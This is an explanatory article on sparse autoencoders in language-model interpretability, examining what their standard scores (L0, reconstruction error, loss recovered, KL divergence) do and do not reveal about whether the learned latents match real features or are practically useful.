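# What summary statistics for sparse autoencoders do and do not reveal about usefulness

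## What is a sparse autoencoder, and which numbers are reported about it?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few directions chosen from many thousands. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept a person can recognise, such as French text or a request for medical advice. SAEs belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of neural networks' internal workings to explain what they do. Nobody can inspect thousands of directions by hand, so the people who build SAEs mostly judge them by a few summary numbers. Researchers disagree about whether those numbers predict practical value.

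### Activations and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model represents the token as a list of numbers, typically a few thousand, called the activation. We can picture the activation as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because a single number often rises for several unrelated concepts.

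SAEs rest on two ideas about how models represent concepts. The first is that each concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, and an activation is roughly the sum of the directions for the concepts present. A feature is a direction that the model itself uses in this way. The second idea, superposition, is that a model stores more features than it has dimensions. A space can hold only as many directions at exact right angles as it has dimensions, but a space with several thousand dimensions can hold vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Features stored this way interfere with each other, but the interference stays small as long as few of them are active at once.

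Both ideas are still hypotheses. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats the first as a useful approximation with known counterexamples. It also points out that neurons can respond to unrelated concepts even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own, and that SAE-type methods can find readable directions where there is no superposition. Readable output from an SAE is therefore weak evidence for the theory behind it.

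### Encoder, latents, decoder

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation x into a long list f, in which almost every entry is zero and none is negative. The decoder turns f back into x̂, an approximation of x. Write E and D for tables of learned weights, b and c for learned offsets, and σ for a rule that sets most values to zero:

f = σ(Ex + b)  and  x̂ = Df + c

Each entry of f belongs to one latent, a unit with a rule for when it fires and a direction that it adds to the reconstruction. The number of latents is the SAE's width. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) uses "latent" to distinguish the learned unit from the feature it may or may not match. Earlier papers used "feature" for both, which makes it easy to assume without evidence that the two match.

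To train an SAE, researchers run a large body of text through the language model, record the activations at one place inside it, and adjust the SAE's weights to make a loss as small as possible. The language model stays fixed. In the original design the loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty on firing, weighted by λ. The penalty adds up firing strengths instead of counting active latents because a count changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient for training. An SAE could lower this penalty without reducing the number of active latents by making every strength tiny and every direction long, so researchers hold the directions at length one.

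For example, suppose an SAE with six latents and a decoder offset of zero receives the activation x = (3.4, 3.7, 2.0). Latent 1 has the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and stands for, say, French text. Latent 2 has the direction (0, 0, 1) and stands for cookery. The encoder multiplies x by each direction, entry by entry, and adds the products. Latent 1 gets 0.6 × 3.4 + 0.8 × 3.7 = 5.0, and latent 2 gets 2.0. Latent 3, with the direction (0.8, −0.6, 0), gets 0.5, but its encoder offset of −1 lowers this to −0.5, which σ turns into zero. The other three latents point away from x and are also zero. The decoder adds 5.0 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) to 2.0 × (0, 0, 1), which makes (3.0, 4.0, 2.0). This differs from x by 0.4 in the first entry and 0.3 in the second, so the squared error is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25.

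Letting latent 3 fire at 0.5 would have rebuilt x exactly, but whether training favours that depends on λ. At λ = 1, the loss is 0.25 + 7 = 7.25 with two active latents and 0 + 7.5 = 7.5 with three, so training favours two. At λ = 0.1, the losses are 0.95 and 0.75, so it favours three. The researcher therefore largely sets the number of active latents by choosing λ, and nothing in the activations determines the right number.

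The same arithmetic exposes a side effect. At λ = 1, firing latent 1 at 4.5 instead of 5 adds 0.25 to the error and saves 0.5 on the penalty, so the SAE learns to understate a concept that is plainly there. This is the shrinkage effect, and Barez and colleagues give it as a main reason for the newer designs. The common architectures differ as follows:

- A ReLU SAE, the original kind, sets negative values to zero and relies on the penalty above to keep most latents off.
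- A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest values on each token.
- A BatchTopK SAE applies the same limit to a whole batch of tokens, so that a complicated token can use more latents than a simple one.
- A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent and leaves a value unchanged once it clears the threshold.
- A Matryoshka SAE, named after the nested Russian dolls, trains several dictionaries of increasing size inside one another and makes each rebuild the activation without help from the latents outside it.

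*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) introduced the last of these. This variant changes the loss but doesn't specify the firing rule, so designers can combine it with any of the others. The nesting forces the first few latents to reconstruct the input passably on their own, which pushes them towards general concepts and leaves the specific ones to later latents.

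### The five standard scores

Papers that introduce or release an SAE usually report some of five numbers. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope releases are the largest open collections, so they are a good test of what a user can expect to find. The first has more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 language models, or over 2,000 if each sparsity level is counted separately. Google DeepMind released the second, for the Gemma 3 models, on 19 December 2025 (*Gemma Scope 2*, 2025). McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe its training and evaluation in a technical paper of the same name.

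| Score | Meaning | Lieberum and colleagues, first release | McDougall and colleagues, second release |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Average number of latents active on one token | Yes | Yes |
| Reconstruction error | Mean squared difference between the original and rebuilt activations | Yes, as the share of variance left unexplained | Yes, in the same form |
| Loss recovered | Share of the model's next-word performance kept when rebuilt activations replace the originals, measured against deleting them | Only the rise in the model's loss | Only the rise in the model's loss |
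| Dead latents | Share of latents that never, or almost never, fire over a large sample of text | Charts of firing frequency | Charts of firing frequency |
| Automated interpretability score | How accurately a language model, given a written description of a latent, predicts which texts make it fire | A related measure, for some SAEs: how well predicted firing strengths match real ones | Yes, shown for a 1-billion-parameter model |

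So even the flagship releases give two of the five numbers in an unusual form, and a reader who wants to compare a Gemma Scope SAE with one from another laboratory may have to compute the missing figure. In the second release, L0, error and loss are measured on 2,048 passages of 1,024 tokens, and firing frequency on 50,000 such passages. Unless the paper notes otherwise, these passages are the same kind of text as the SAEs' training data.

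L0 is also used to label released SAEs. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* sorts the SAEs into small (10 to 20 active latents), medium (30 to 60) and big (90 to 150), and suggests that most people looking for latents tied to some behaviour use a medium one with a width of about 262,000. Researchers also use the scores to guide SAE design. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) argued for a new architecture based on reconstruction and sparsity, and assumed that its latents would be about as easy for people to interpret as TopK's because the two architectures are similar. That assumption is reasonable, but the paper did not test it directly, even though interpretability was the goal.

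### Why researchers rely on these numbers

The better test would be to compare an SAE's latents with a list of the model's true features. This is easy with artificial data, because the experimenters choose the features themselves. Bussmann and colleagues built inputs of 20 numbers from a tree of features, each with a known direction. A "child" feature could appear only together with its "parent", just as a comma is always also a punctuation mark. They then trained a standard SAE with exactly as many latents as there were features. The latent for a parent stopped firing whenever one of its children was present, because the child's latent had come to represent the parent too, and training favors using fewer active latents. This fault is called feature absorption.

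No such key exists for a language model, because nobody knows how many features one has, what they are, or whether "feature" is the right unit everywhere in the network. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for comparing SAEs, give this as the reason researchers train and grade SAEs on stand-ins such as sparsity and reconstruction. These stand-ins need no labelled data and apply to any model. They also follow from the theory, because if activations really are sums of a few directions, an SAE that has found those directions should rebuild the activations well with few latents. But an SAE that rebuilds activations well with few latents may not have found the right directions.

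Lieberum and colleagues, who build SAEs, wrote in 2024 that there was no consensus on a reliable measure of an SAE's quality. McDougall and colleagues, who also build them, repeated this almost word for word in 2025.

### What counts as useful

For someone deciding whether to adopt an SAE, it is useful if it helps with a task that can be stated without mentioning interpretability, and does so at least as well as simpler methods. One such task is flagging messages that ask for help building a weapon. Finding latents with clear meanings doesn't count, because it is a goal only for people who already care about latents. The comparison with simpler methods matters as much as the task, because SAEs take a lot of compute to train (the first Gemma Scope took over a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3), and there is no reason to build one if a method that needs almost no compute does the same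 job.

The standard simple method for detecting a concept is a linear probe. A researcher collects examples with and without the concept, records the model's raw activations on them, and fits one weight per number in the activation. The probe classifies the concept as present if the weighted sum passes a threshold. A sparse probe does the same with a few SAE latents in place of the raw activation. Karvonen and colleagues pick the one, two or five latents whose average firing differs most between the two sets of examples, and fit the classifier on those.

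In principle, a sparse probe has less information to work with than a probe trained on the full activation. An SAE computes its latents from the activation, so they can't add information, and imperfect reconstruction shows that some has been lost. The sparse probe could still generalize better. If the latents match real concepts, a rule that uses two or three of them might keep working on unfamiliar data, while a probe that can use every number in the activation may have fit coincidences in its training data.

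Researchers disagree about how much it would prove if linear probes beat SAEs. In an online exchange with members of Google DeepMind's team, Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, argued that even a perfect SAE might not help sparse probes perform better on new data, because that advantage depends on the further assumption that classifiers relying on few concepts generalise better. A member of the team replied that SAEs justified on practical grounds ought to help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent, and that performing much worse than linear probes suggests the SAE has missed the right concepts. Both can be right, since an SAE that loses the comparison was not useful for that task but may still describe the model well.

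There is also work that an SAE can do and a linear probe cannot. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva et al., 2025) divides the uses of SAEs by whether the concept is an input or an output. Detection, steering (pushing a model's output towards a chosen concept) and the removal of knowledge all start with a concept that somebody has named. In other tasks the concept is the answer, as when a researcher asks which concepts in a news headline predict clicks, or what a model represents internally while it adds two numbers. "Unknown" here means only that the researcher could not have named the answer beforehand, and the answer may be as ordinary as "surprise". An SAE produces a list of candidate concepts as a matter of course, but a probe cannot, because it needs labelled examples of a concept before it can start.

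Discovery can still meet the first half of the definition of "useful", since the question about headlines does not mention interpretability. The second half is harder to apply because there is often no simple method to compare SAEs with. But Marks conceded that plain semantic search of the training data was competitive with SAEs in a test where investigators had to work out what was wrong with a model.

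Marks also described a case between the two kinds, in which the concept is known but nobody has data that isolates it. One example is a classifier that guesses people's professions from short biographies and relies partly on gender, when no available labels separate gender from profession. Without such labels, a linear probe for gender can't be trained, but a person can still read the descriptions of an SAE's latents and switch off the ones about gender. Marks and colleagues had done this successfully. Deleting gendered words from the text was later found to perform well on the same task too, and Marks accepted that this weakened the case for expecting the SAE method to work on harder problems.

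## What do sparsity and reconstruction error show?

Low L0 and low reconstruction error show that an SAE reconstructs activations accurately with few active latents per input, but not that those latents match the model's own features. Training can improve both numbers by making the match worse.

### The formulas

All three measures are averages over a large sample of tokens. Write x for an activation, x̂ for its reconstruction and x̄ for the average activation:

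- L0 = average of (number of latents that fire on x)
- Mean squared error = average of ‖x − x̂‖²
- Explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) ÷ (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

The divisor in the last formula is the error from guessing the average activation every time. An explained variance of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than that guess, and 1 means it is perfect. Mean squared error depends on the scale of the activations, which varies between models and layers, so explained variance is better suited to comparing them.

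Reconstruction error also depends on which tokens are evaluated. SAEs reconstruct tokens near the start of a passage more easily than later ones, so Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) left out the first 200 tokens of each passage when they studied errors in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. An evaluation that includes those tokens will give a lower error for the same SAE.

Massive activations cause a more serious problem. These are huge values that a few entries of the activation take on certain tokens, largely regardless of what the text is about. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that these values put between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in a single direction in the middle layers of ten language models. An SAE that reconstructs this direction well gets a high score almost regardless of how well it reconstructs the rest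 of the activation. If the direction holds 99% of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it perfectly, a reported 0.2% of unexplained variance means that the SAE has missed 20% of the remaining variance.

Real cases can be worse than that. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Leaving out the first token of each passage fixes the problem in some models but not in this one. The distortion is milder for Gemma Scope 2, where the unexplained share of variance outside the dominant direction is about 2.1 times the overall unexplained share. An explained variance of 99% therefore means little without knowing how the variance is distributed.

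### The curve of error against L0

Letting more latents fire can lower the reconstruction error, so researchers consider error and sparsity together. For each architecture, they train several SAEs at different values of L0 and plot error against L0. They judge the architecture with the lower curve to be better.

Karvonen and colleagues plotted loss recovered, rather than reconstruction error, against L0 for seven SAE architectures on Gemma 2 2B. Below an L0 of 100, BatchTopK came first, followed by TopK and JumpReLU. Matryoshka came fifth and ReLU last. Between 100 and 500, most of the gaps between architectures nearly closed. They consider a good curve necessary but not sufficient for a good SAE.

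Low L0 and low reconstruction error aren't sufficient for an SAE to be useful. An SAE of unlimited width could have one latent for every distinct direction that activations in the data take, and let only the latent with the highest score fire. A latent's score is the length of the activation x times the cosine of the angle between x and the latent's direction. The cosine reaches 1 only for the latent that points exactly along x, so that latent fires at a strength equal to the length of x and reconstructs x perfectly. This SAE has an L0 of 1 and an error of 0, so no SAE that fires at least one latent per token can do better on either measure. But it is only a lookup table, in which no latent represents anything that two different contexts have in common, so a person who studied the latents would learn nothing about how the model represents concepts.

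No real SAE is nearly that wide, but SAEs of ordinary width can also score well with the wrong latents. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, on synthetic data with known features, three architectures explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features.

Delisle and Tan show that SAEs with almost the same sparsity and reconstruction error can differ greatly in how reproducible their latents are. They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 from several random starting points and picked the 50 latents in each whose removal hurt the model most. On average, only 6.4% of these had a close match in another run. Adding a small penalty on firing strengths raised that to 94.9%, while L0 went from 64.00 to 63.47 and the unexplained variance outside the dominant direction went from 13.94% to 13.87%. Agreement between runs doesn't prove that the latents are right, but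 latents that change with the random starting point can't all be the model's own features.

### Feature absorption in numbers

Suppose a model represents "animal" with the direction a and "pig" with the direction p, both of length one and at right angles. A tenth of animal texts are about pigs. The activation is a + p on those and a on the rest. Two SAEs can rebuild these activations perfectly:

| | Separate latents | Absorbed latents |
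|---|---|---|
| Direction of the "animal" latent | a | a |
| Direction of the "pig" latent | p | (a + p)/√2 |
| Latents that fire on a pig text | Both | "Pig" only |
| Mean L0 on animal texts | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Error | 0 | 0 |
| Animal texts on which "animal" fires | 100% | 90% |

The absorbed version is better on the plot because it has the same error and a lower L0. It also has a lower loss under the original training objective, which adds up firing strengths, because the penalty averages 1.1 for separate latents and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × √2 ≈ 1.04 for absorbed ones. The encoder can easily produce the absorbed version by subtracting the "pig" reading from the "animal" reading, which gives 1 on other animals and 0 on pigs.

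The missing tenth consists of the texts about pigs. Someone who used the "animal" latent to find texts about animals would miss all of these, and wouldn't discover this by looking at the texts on which the latent fires.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) named feature absorption and isolated its cause using four artificial features. When the features appeared independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one could appear only alongside another, more general feature, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one but still recovered the other two.

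They then found absorption in language models by studying a concept with known answers, the first letter of a word. One Gemma Scope SAE has a main latent that fires on most words starting with S but not on "short". A second latent fires on "short" in its various spellings. The "starts with S" component of its direction is only about a fifth as large as the main latent's, but the second latent fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount. Switching off this second latent badly hurt the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". The effect was no longer significant when the researchers first removed the latent's "starts with S" component, so the latent for "short" was carrying the first-letter information in place of the main one.

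Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the width or L0 didn't remove it. But first letters are an unusually convenient test case, and we can't infer from this result how often absorption affects concepts such as deception.

More training is unlikely to help, because the merged latents have the lower loss. In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) calculated when the loss favors a related merger, in which several specific concepts collapse into one general latent. Suppose k concepts from one family are active at once, each made of a shared direction plus an individual part of length α, and every active latent adds a penalty of λ. Separate latents for the concepts add a total penalty of kλ and leave no error, while one shared latent adds a penalty of λ and leaves a squared error of kα². The shared latent therefore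 has the lower loss when λ is above α²k/(k − 1), which is 0.5 for two concepts with α = 0.5. In synthetic data, the switch to a shared latent came within 15% of the predicted λ in all 30 settings they tried.

Changing the loss can reduce absorption. Bussmann and colleagues found that a Matryoshka SAE kept its parent latents firing and recovered the true directions on the same artificial tree of features where a standard SAE had absorbed the parents. The Matryoshka SAE came fifth on the curve, so a researcher who chose by the curve alone would not have chosen it.

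### An L0 that is too low mixes concepts

Absorption occurs only when one concept implies another. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes a broader fault that arises whenever the SAE can activate fewer latents on an input than the input has active features.

Their simplest example has two concepts, again with directions of length one at right angles, and an SAE that can fire only one latent per input. The first concept appears alone on 40% of inputs, and both appear together on another 40%. If the first latent points exactly along the first concept, it reconstructs the first group perfectly but misses the second concept entirely in the other group, for a mean error of 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. If the latent instead points along a mix of the two directions, in the proportions 0.6 to 0.4 and rescaled to length one, the error rises to about 0.31 on the first group and falls to about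 0.08 on the other. The mean error drops to 0.15, less than half its previous value, even though the latent now represents neither concept.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso proved that the same pressure exists with any number of features. When L0 is too low, there is always a small change to the correct directions that reduces the error, so training moves away from the correct solution even if it starts there. They confirmed this with five artificial features, with an average of two active at a time. At an L0 of 2, the SAE learned all five. When the SAE started from the correct solution but trained at an L0 of 1.8, four of the latents picked up a component of the fifth feature, which was positively correlated with theirs. When they made the correlation negative, the component was negative too. In a language model, this might mean that a latent for French poetry also contains a small negative component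 of a Harry Potter feature.

In an experiment with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE trained at an L0 of 5 had a reconstruction error of 2.73. An SAE built by hand from the true features and held to the same L0 had an error of 4.88. This is evidence that a good SAE doesn't need a good curve of reconstruction error against sparsity. Researchers who relied on that curve could reject a training method that found exactly the right features.

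Setting L0 too high also produced wrong latents, but many latents remained correct, whereas setting it too low damaged all of them. An SAE whose L0 was lowered from 20 to 11 during training ended up with the correct features, but one whose L0 was raised from 2 to 11 never fully recovered.

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso proposed an indirect check. When L0 is wrong, latents pick up the same extra concept and point in more similar directions, so the average similarity between latents should rise. In the artificial data, this average was lowest at the true L0. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, which was also roughly where sparse probes worked best. Most public SAEs they looked at have an L0 under 100.

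Its proposers recommend this check mainly for ruling out clearly wrong values, and neither they nor I take it to show that 200 is the right L0. In some layers, the similarity barely changes over a wide range of L0 values. The right L0 also depends on the SAE's width. In the artificial data, it fell from 11 to 7.6 for an SAE with half as many latents. The best value depends on the task too, since Chanin and colleagues found the cleanest first-letter latents at an L0 between about 25 and 100. At an L0 of 750, some latents in Gemma 2 2B seemed to fire too often and others too rarely, so a single average may not suit every latent.

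### A higher L0 can make latents less dependable

Raising L0 can also make latents less sensitive. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a latent that fires on a text still fires on a paraphrase of it. They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 at three widths and three values of K, the limit on active latents, and focused on rare latents, which fired on 0.5% to 5% of inputs.

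Rare latents survived the paraphrase 64.5% of the time at K = 32, 59.1% at K = 64, and 49.7% at K = 128. Width made a difference of only about two percentage points. Over the same increase in K, reconstruction error at the largest width fell from 1.35 to 0.89, so someone evaluating the autoencoders by error would have concluded that they were steadily improving.

This happens because the scores near a TopK SAE's cutoff get closer together as K grows. The gap between the lowest-scoring latent kept and the highest-scoring one rejected was under 0.01 on 10% of texts at K = 32 and on 54% at K = 128. With gaps that small, slightly rewording a text reorders the latents. Those closest to the cutoff dropped out 94% of the time, and those furthest above it less than 1% of the time.

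Huang and colleagues also added a training term that rewards an SAE for ranking the latents active on a text above competing latents when the text is paraphrased. On new texts, this raised the survival rate of rare latents from 46.7% to 55.5%, while error rose only from 0.880 to 0.888 and the share of working latents hardly changed. The SAEs trained with and without the term therefore had the same K and nearly the same error, but differed by almost nine points in reliability. The term may not be widely useful, since it gained less than two points on a Qwen model and lost almost one on Gemma 2 9B.

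The absolute percentages deserve some caution, and the trend with K is more informative. A latent for a particular word should switch off when that word disappears, so not every dropout is a fault. The researchers also averaged the activations over each text before applying the SAE, although it was trained to reconstruct activations from single tokens.

This result may be compatible with *Sparse but Wrong*, even though *Sparse but Wrong* found that most SAEs had too low an L0. GPT-2 is a much smaller model than Gemma 2 2B, so 128 latents could be too many for it. The papers also measure different faults. One measures what a latent's direction contains, and the other measures whether the latent fires consistently. Neither paper measured both faults on the same SAEs. In both papers, reconstruction error improved while the latents got worse.

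### What the leftover error contains

Engels and colleagues found a good deal of structure in the part of an activation that an SAE fails to rebuild, so losing it could do more harm than losing random noise. In public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, they predicted the error vector using only weighted sums of the original activation's entries. This accounted for between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the SAE. Predicting only the size of the error worked better, usually accounting for 70% to 95%. Most tokens that small SAEs rebuilt badly were also rebuilt badly by larger ones.

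The predictable part, or linear error, shrank as SAEs got wider, which suggests it includes features the SAE had not yet learned. The rest, the nonlinear error, stayed roughly constant in the middle layers at a given L0, even as width grew by orders of magnitude. If that trend continues, wider SAEs alone will never remove it. Engels and colleagues also trained a new SAE on each part. The one trained on nonlinear error reconstructed its target less accurately, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. A better method of choosing which latents fire reduced the total error slightly but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

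Both parts matter to the model. Adding either one back to the reconstruction improved next-word prediction roughly in proportion to its size.

A later paper, *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), offers a partial explanation. It compared Gemma Scope with SAEs trained only on clinical text. The clinical SAEs left a smaller error on clinical text, and a larger share of that error was nonlinear. This fits the idea that general-purpose SAEs miss learnable features because they have to spread their latents over too many subjects.

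Another possibility is that some information takes too many latents to describe. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) uses a simplified model of reasoning text, in which activations combine a simple recurring signal with variation across many dimensions, such as differences in phrasing or in how the steps are divided. It proves that a sparsity penalty suppresses this variation even if the SAE has all the directions it needs to rebuild the activation exactly. The proof covers an idealised choice of latents, not the full training process, but it shows how an SAE could omit information that its dictionary can express.

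Massive activations explain some of the error too. Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back to the output. At the same L0, this cut the error outside that direction by 33.9% in Qwen 2.5 7B. In the other models they tested, the reduction was between 0.8% and 4.9%, so most of the error in those models must have another source.

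## What does "loss recovered" show?

Loss recovered measures how much an SAE's mistakes harm the model's next-word predictions, which reconstruction error doesn't measure. But the usual way of scaling it makes mediocre SAEs look nearly perfect, and averaging it over ordinary text reveals almost nothing about rare concepts.

### Measuring it

At each position in a text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. The loss at that position, measured in nats, is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 100% gives a loss of 0, and a probability of 10% gives a loss of 2.3. Researchers average the loss over many tokens.

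*Beyond Redundancy* (2025) describes the measurement as three runs of the model on the same text:

1. Run the model unchanged and record the intact loss.
2. Run it again, but replace one layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and let the later layers continue from there. This gives the spliced loss.
3. Run it a third time with that layer's activations set to zero. This gives the zeroed loss.

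Loss recovered = (zeroed loss − spliced loss) ÷ (zeroed loss − intact loss)

An SAE that always outputs zeros scores 0%, and one that reconstructs its input perfectly scores 100% (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024, *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*). The score is negative if substituting the reconstructions raises the model's loss more than substituting zeros does.

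In an invented example, the intact loss is 2.4, the zeroed loss is 12 and the spliced loss is 2.6. The SAE recovers (12 − 2.6) ÷ (12 − 2.4) = 9.4 ÷ 9.6, or about 98%. Even so, the loss has risen by 0.2, so the model typically gives the correct token 18% less probability than before.

### Why nearly every SAE scores well

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) objected in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that zeroing the activations raises the loss so much that even an SAE that explains the model's behaviour very poorly can score highly. The loss of 12 in the example is about what the model would get by guessing at random among 160,000 tokens, so an SAE that raised the loss from 2.4 to 3.4 would still score almost 90%.

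They proposed expressing the damage as training compute instead. A language model's loss falls slowly and fairly predictably as training compute increases, so researchers can estimate how much compute it would take to train a model whose loss equals the spliced loss. Suppose that loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. A model with a loss of 2.6 then needs (2.4 ÷ 2.6)²⁰ ≈ 0.20 times as much compute as one with a loss of 2.4. By this measure, splicing in the SAE that recovered 98% of the loss is equivalent to removing about four-fifths of the model's training compute.

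Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations from five-sixths of the way through the model. When they spliced the SAE in, the loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The same SAE scored 98.2% on loss recovered, which they reported in a footnote. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), listed the tenfold drop in equivalent compute as a limitation.

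Few people outside the large laboratories can calculate compute-equivalent loss, because it requires the losses of comparable models trained with different amounts of compute. It also doesn't show that GPT-4 with an SAE behaves like a smaller model, since two models with the same average loss can fail on different tokens.

A simpler change is to replace the activations with their average instead of zero. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, warn that scores from the two baselines aren't comparable. If the average gave a loss of 6 in the invented example, the scores would be:

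| Spliced loss | Rise in loss | Loss recovered, zero baseline | Loss recovered, average baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.1 | 99% | 97% |
| 2.6 | 0.2 | 98% | 94% |
| 3.0 | 0.6 | 94% | 83% |
| 3.6 | 1.2 | 88% | 67% |

Scores from different places in a model aren't comparable either. Many SAEs reconstruct the residual stream, the running total to which each part of the model adds its output. Others reconstruct the output of a single part, which is usually a small fraction of the total, so deleting it raises the loss much less. Suppose that deleting one part's output raises the loss from 2.4 to only 2.6, and an SAE for that part gives a spliced loss of 2.42. That SAE scores 90%, although it raises the loss by only 0.02. The residual-stream SAE in the first example raised the loss ten times as much but scored 98%.

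### The plain rise in loss and the KL divergence

Researchers can avoid the baseline by reporting the spliced loss minus the intact loss, as Lieberum and colleagues did for Gemma Scope. This difference still depends on the test text. Of the kinds of text they tried, the loss rose least on formulaic mathematics problems and most on multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament. They suspect the latter is because the SAEs were trained mostly on English text.

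Another alternative is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the model's full set of predictions before and after the splice. If the intact model gives token t the probability p(t) and the spliced model gives it q(t), then

KL = sum over all tokens t of p(t) × ln(p(t) ÷ q(t))

The loss depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next, so it can miss large changes in the other probabilities. Suppose the intact model gives "tea" 50%, "coffee" 40% and "water" 10%, and the spliced model gives them 10%, 40% and 50%. If the next word is "coffee", the loss is 0.92 in both cases, as if the SAE had changed nothing. The KL divergence, which compares the full distributions, is 0.5 × ln 5 + 0.1 × ln 0.2 ≈ 0.64.

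Averaging over many tokens removes only some of this difference. A reconstruction sometimes raises the probability of the right token by luck, and these gains offset losses elsewhere in the text. The KL divergence is never negative, so changes at different positions can't cancel. This makes it the better measure of whether the spliced model still behaves like the original, while the rise in loss measures whether it still predicts well. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) rescales the KL divergence too, dividing it by the divergence that zeroed activations cause, which brings back the baseline problem.

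### When reconstruction error predicts the loss

When Gao and colleagues kept L0 fixed and varied only the width of their SAEs, reconstruction error and loss gave almost the same information. Both the rise in loss and the KL divergence followed a power law in the reconstruction error. Each halving of the error cut the rise in loss by the same factor, so the loss could be predicted from the error.

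The relationship between reconstruction error and loss depends on the SAE's design, how many latents it uses, and where it is in the model. At the same reconstruction error, Gao and colleagues' TopK SAEs harmed the model's predictions less than other designs did. When they let a trained TopK SAE use many more latents than it had used in training, the error got much worse but the loss worsened less. Lieberum and colleagues found that SAEs at different places in a model left similar shares of variance unexplained, but those on the residual stream raised the loss more. They suggest that even a small error in the residual stream matters because all later layers depend on it.

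Reconstruction error and loss can diverge because the error counts all directions equally, while the model is much more sensitive to some directions than to others. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) reports that the size of a random change to the output of a model's MLP layers (one of its two main kinds of component) correlates only weakly with the change's effect on the loss.

Shi and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the direction with the most variance at one point in a model had almost no effect on the output after the first token. A standard SAE used 593 latents for this direction, while an end-to-end SAE, trained to preserve the model's output instead of its activations, used two.

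The opposite also happens, as in another experiment that Shi and colleagues review. Researchers split the vectors for various concepts into a part built from directions that strongly influence the model's later words, and a remainder. The first part typically held only 6% to 7% of the variance. When the researchers swapped it for the corresponding part of a different concept, the new concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. An SAE could have a low error and still lose most of what matters for behaviour, at least for concepts like these.

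These cases are good reasons to prefer a measure based on the model's output, but a good score on such a measure doesn't show that an SAE has found the right latents. End-to-end SAEs have a low KL divergence despite a high reconstruction error. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) note in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* that the simplest kind might achieve this by sending information along a different path through the model than usual. They also found that the directions of end-to-end SAEs affected GPT-2's output no more strongly than those of ordinary SAEs. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, even SAEs whose directions had to stay close to random starting values roughly matched fully trained ReLU SAEs on loss and KL divergence.

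Models trained on chess or Othello moves allow a more direct check, because researchers know the state of the board and can test whether latents track it. Shi and colleagues report that widening SAEs for these models from 4,096 to 8,192 latents improved how well the latents tracked the board, but scores that don't use the board, such as loss recovered, did not distinguish the two widths.

### SAE errors compared with random errors

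In 2024, Gurnee tested whether SAE errors in GPT-2 were worse than random errors of the same size. For each activation, Gurnee compared the SAE's reconstruction with a random point equally far from the original. The reconstruction changed the model's predictions much more, with a KL divergence roughly 2 to 4.5 times as high, depending on the layer, even though both points had the same reconstruction error.

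Lee and Heimersheim repeated the test and confirmed the gap, but argued that the comparison was unfair. Real activations vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. A purely random direction consists mostly of directions in which real activations vary little, and the model may be less sensitive to those. Earlier researchers had tried to fix this by moving from the original activation towards a different one, but that partly subtracts the original, which does extra damage.

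Lee and Heimersheim instead took the difference between two unrelated activations and moved the original activation the usual distance in that direction. The resulting KL divergence was generally close to the SAE's, although the match varied considerably between layers. Engels and colleagues later summarised the replies to Gurnee as showing that the effect disappears, a somewhat stronger result than Lee and Heimersheim found.

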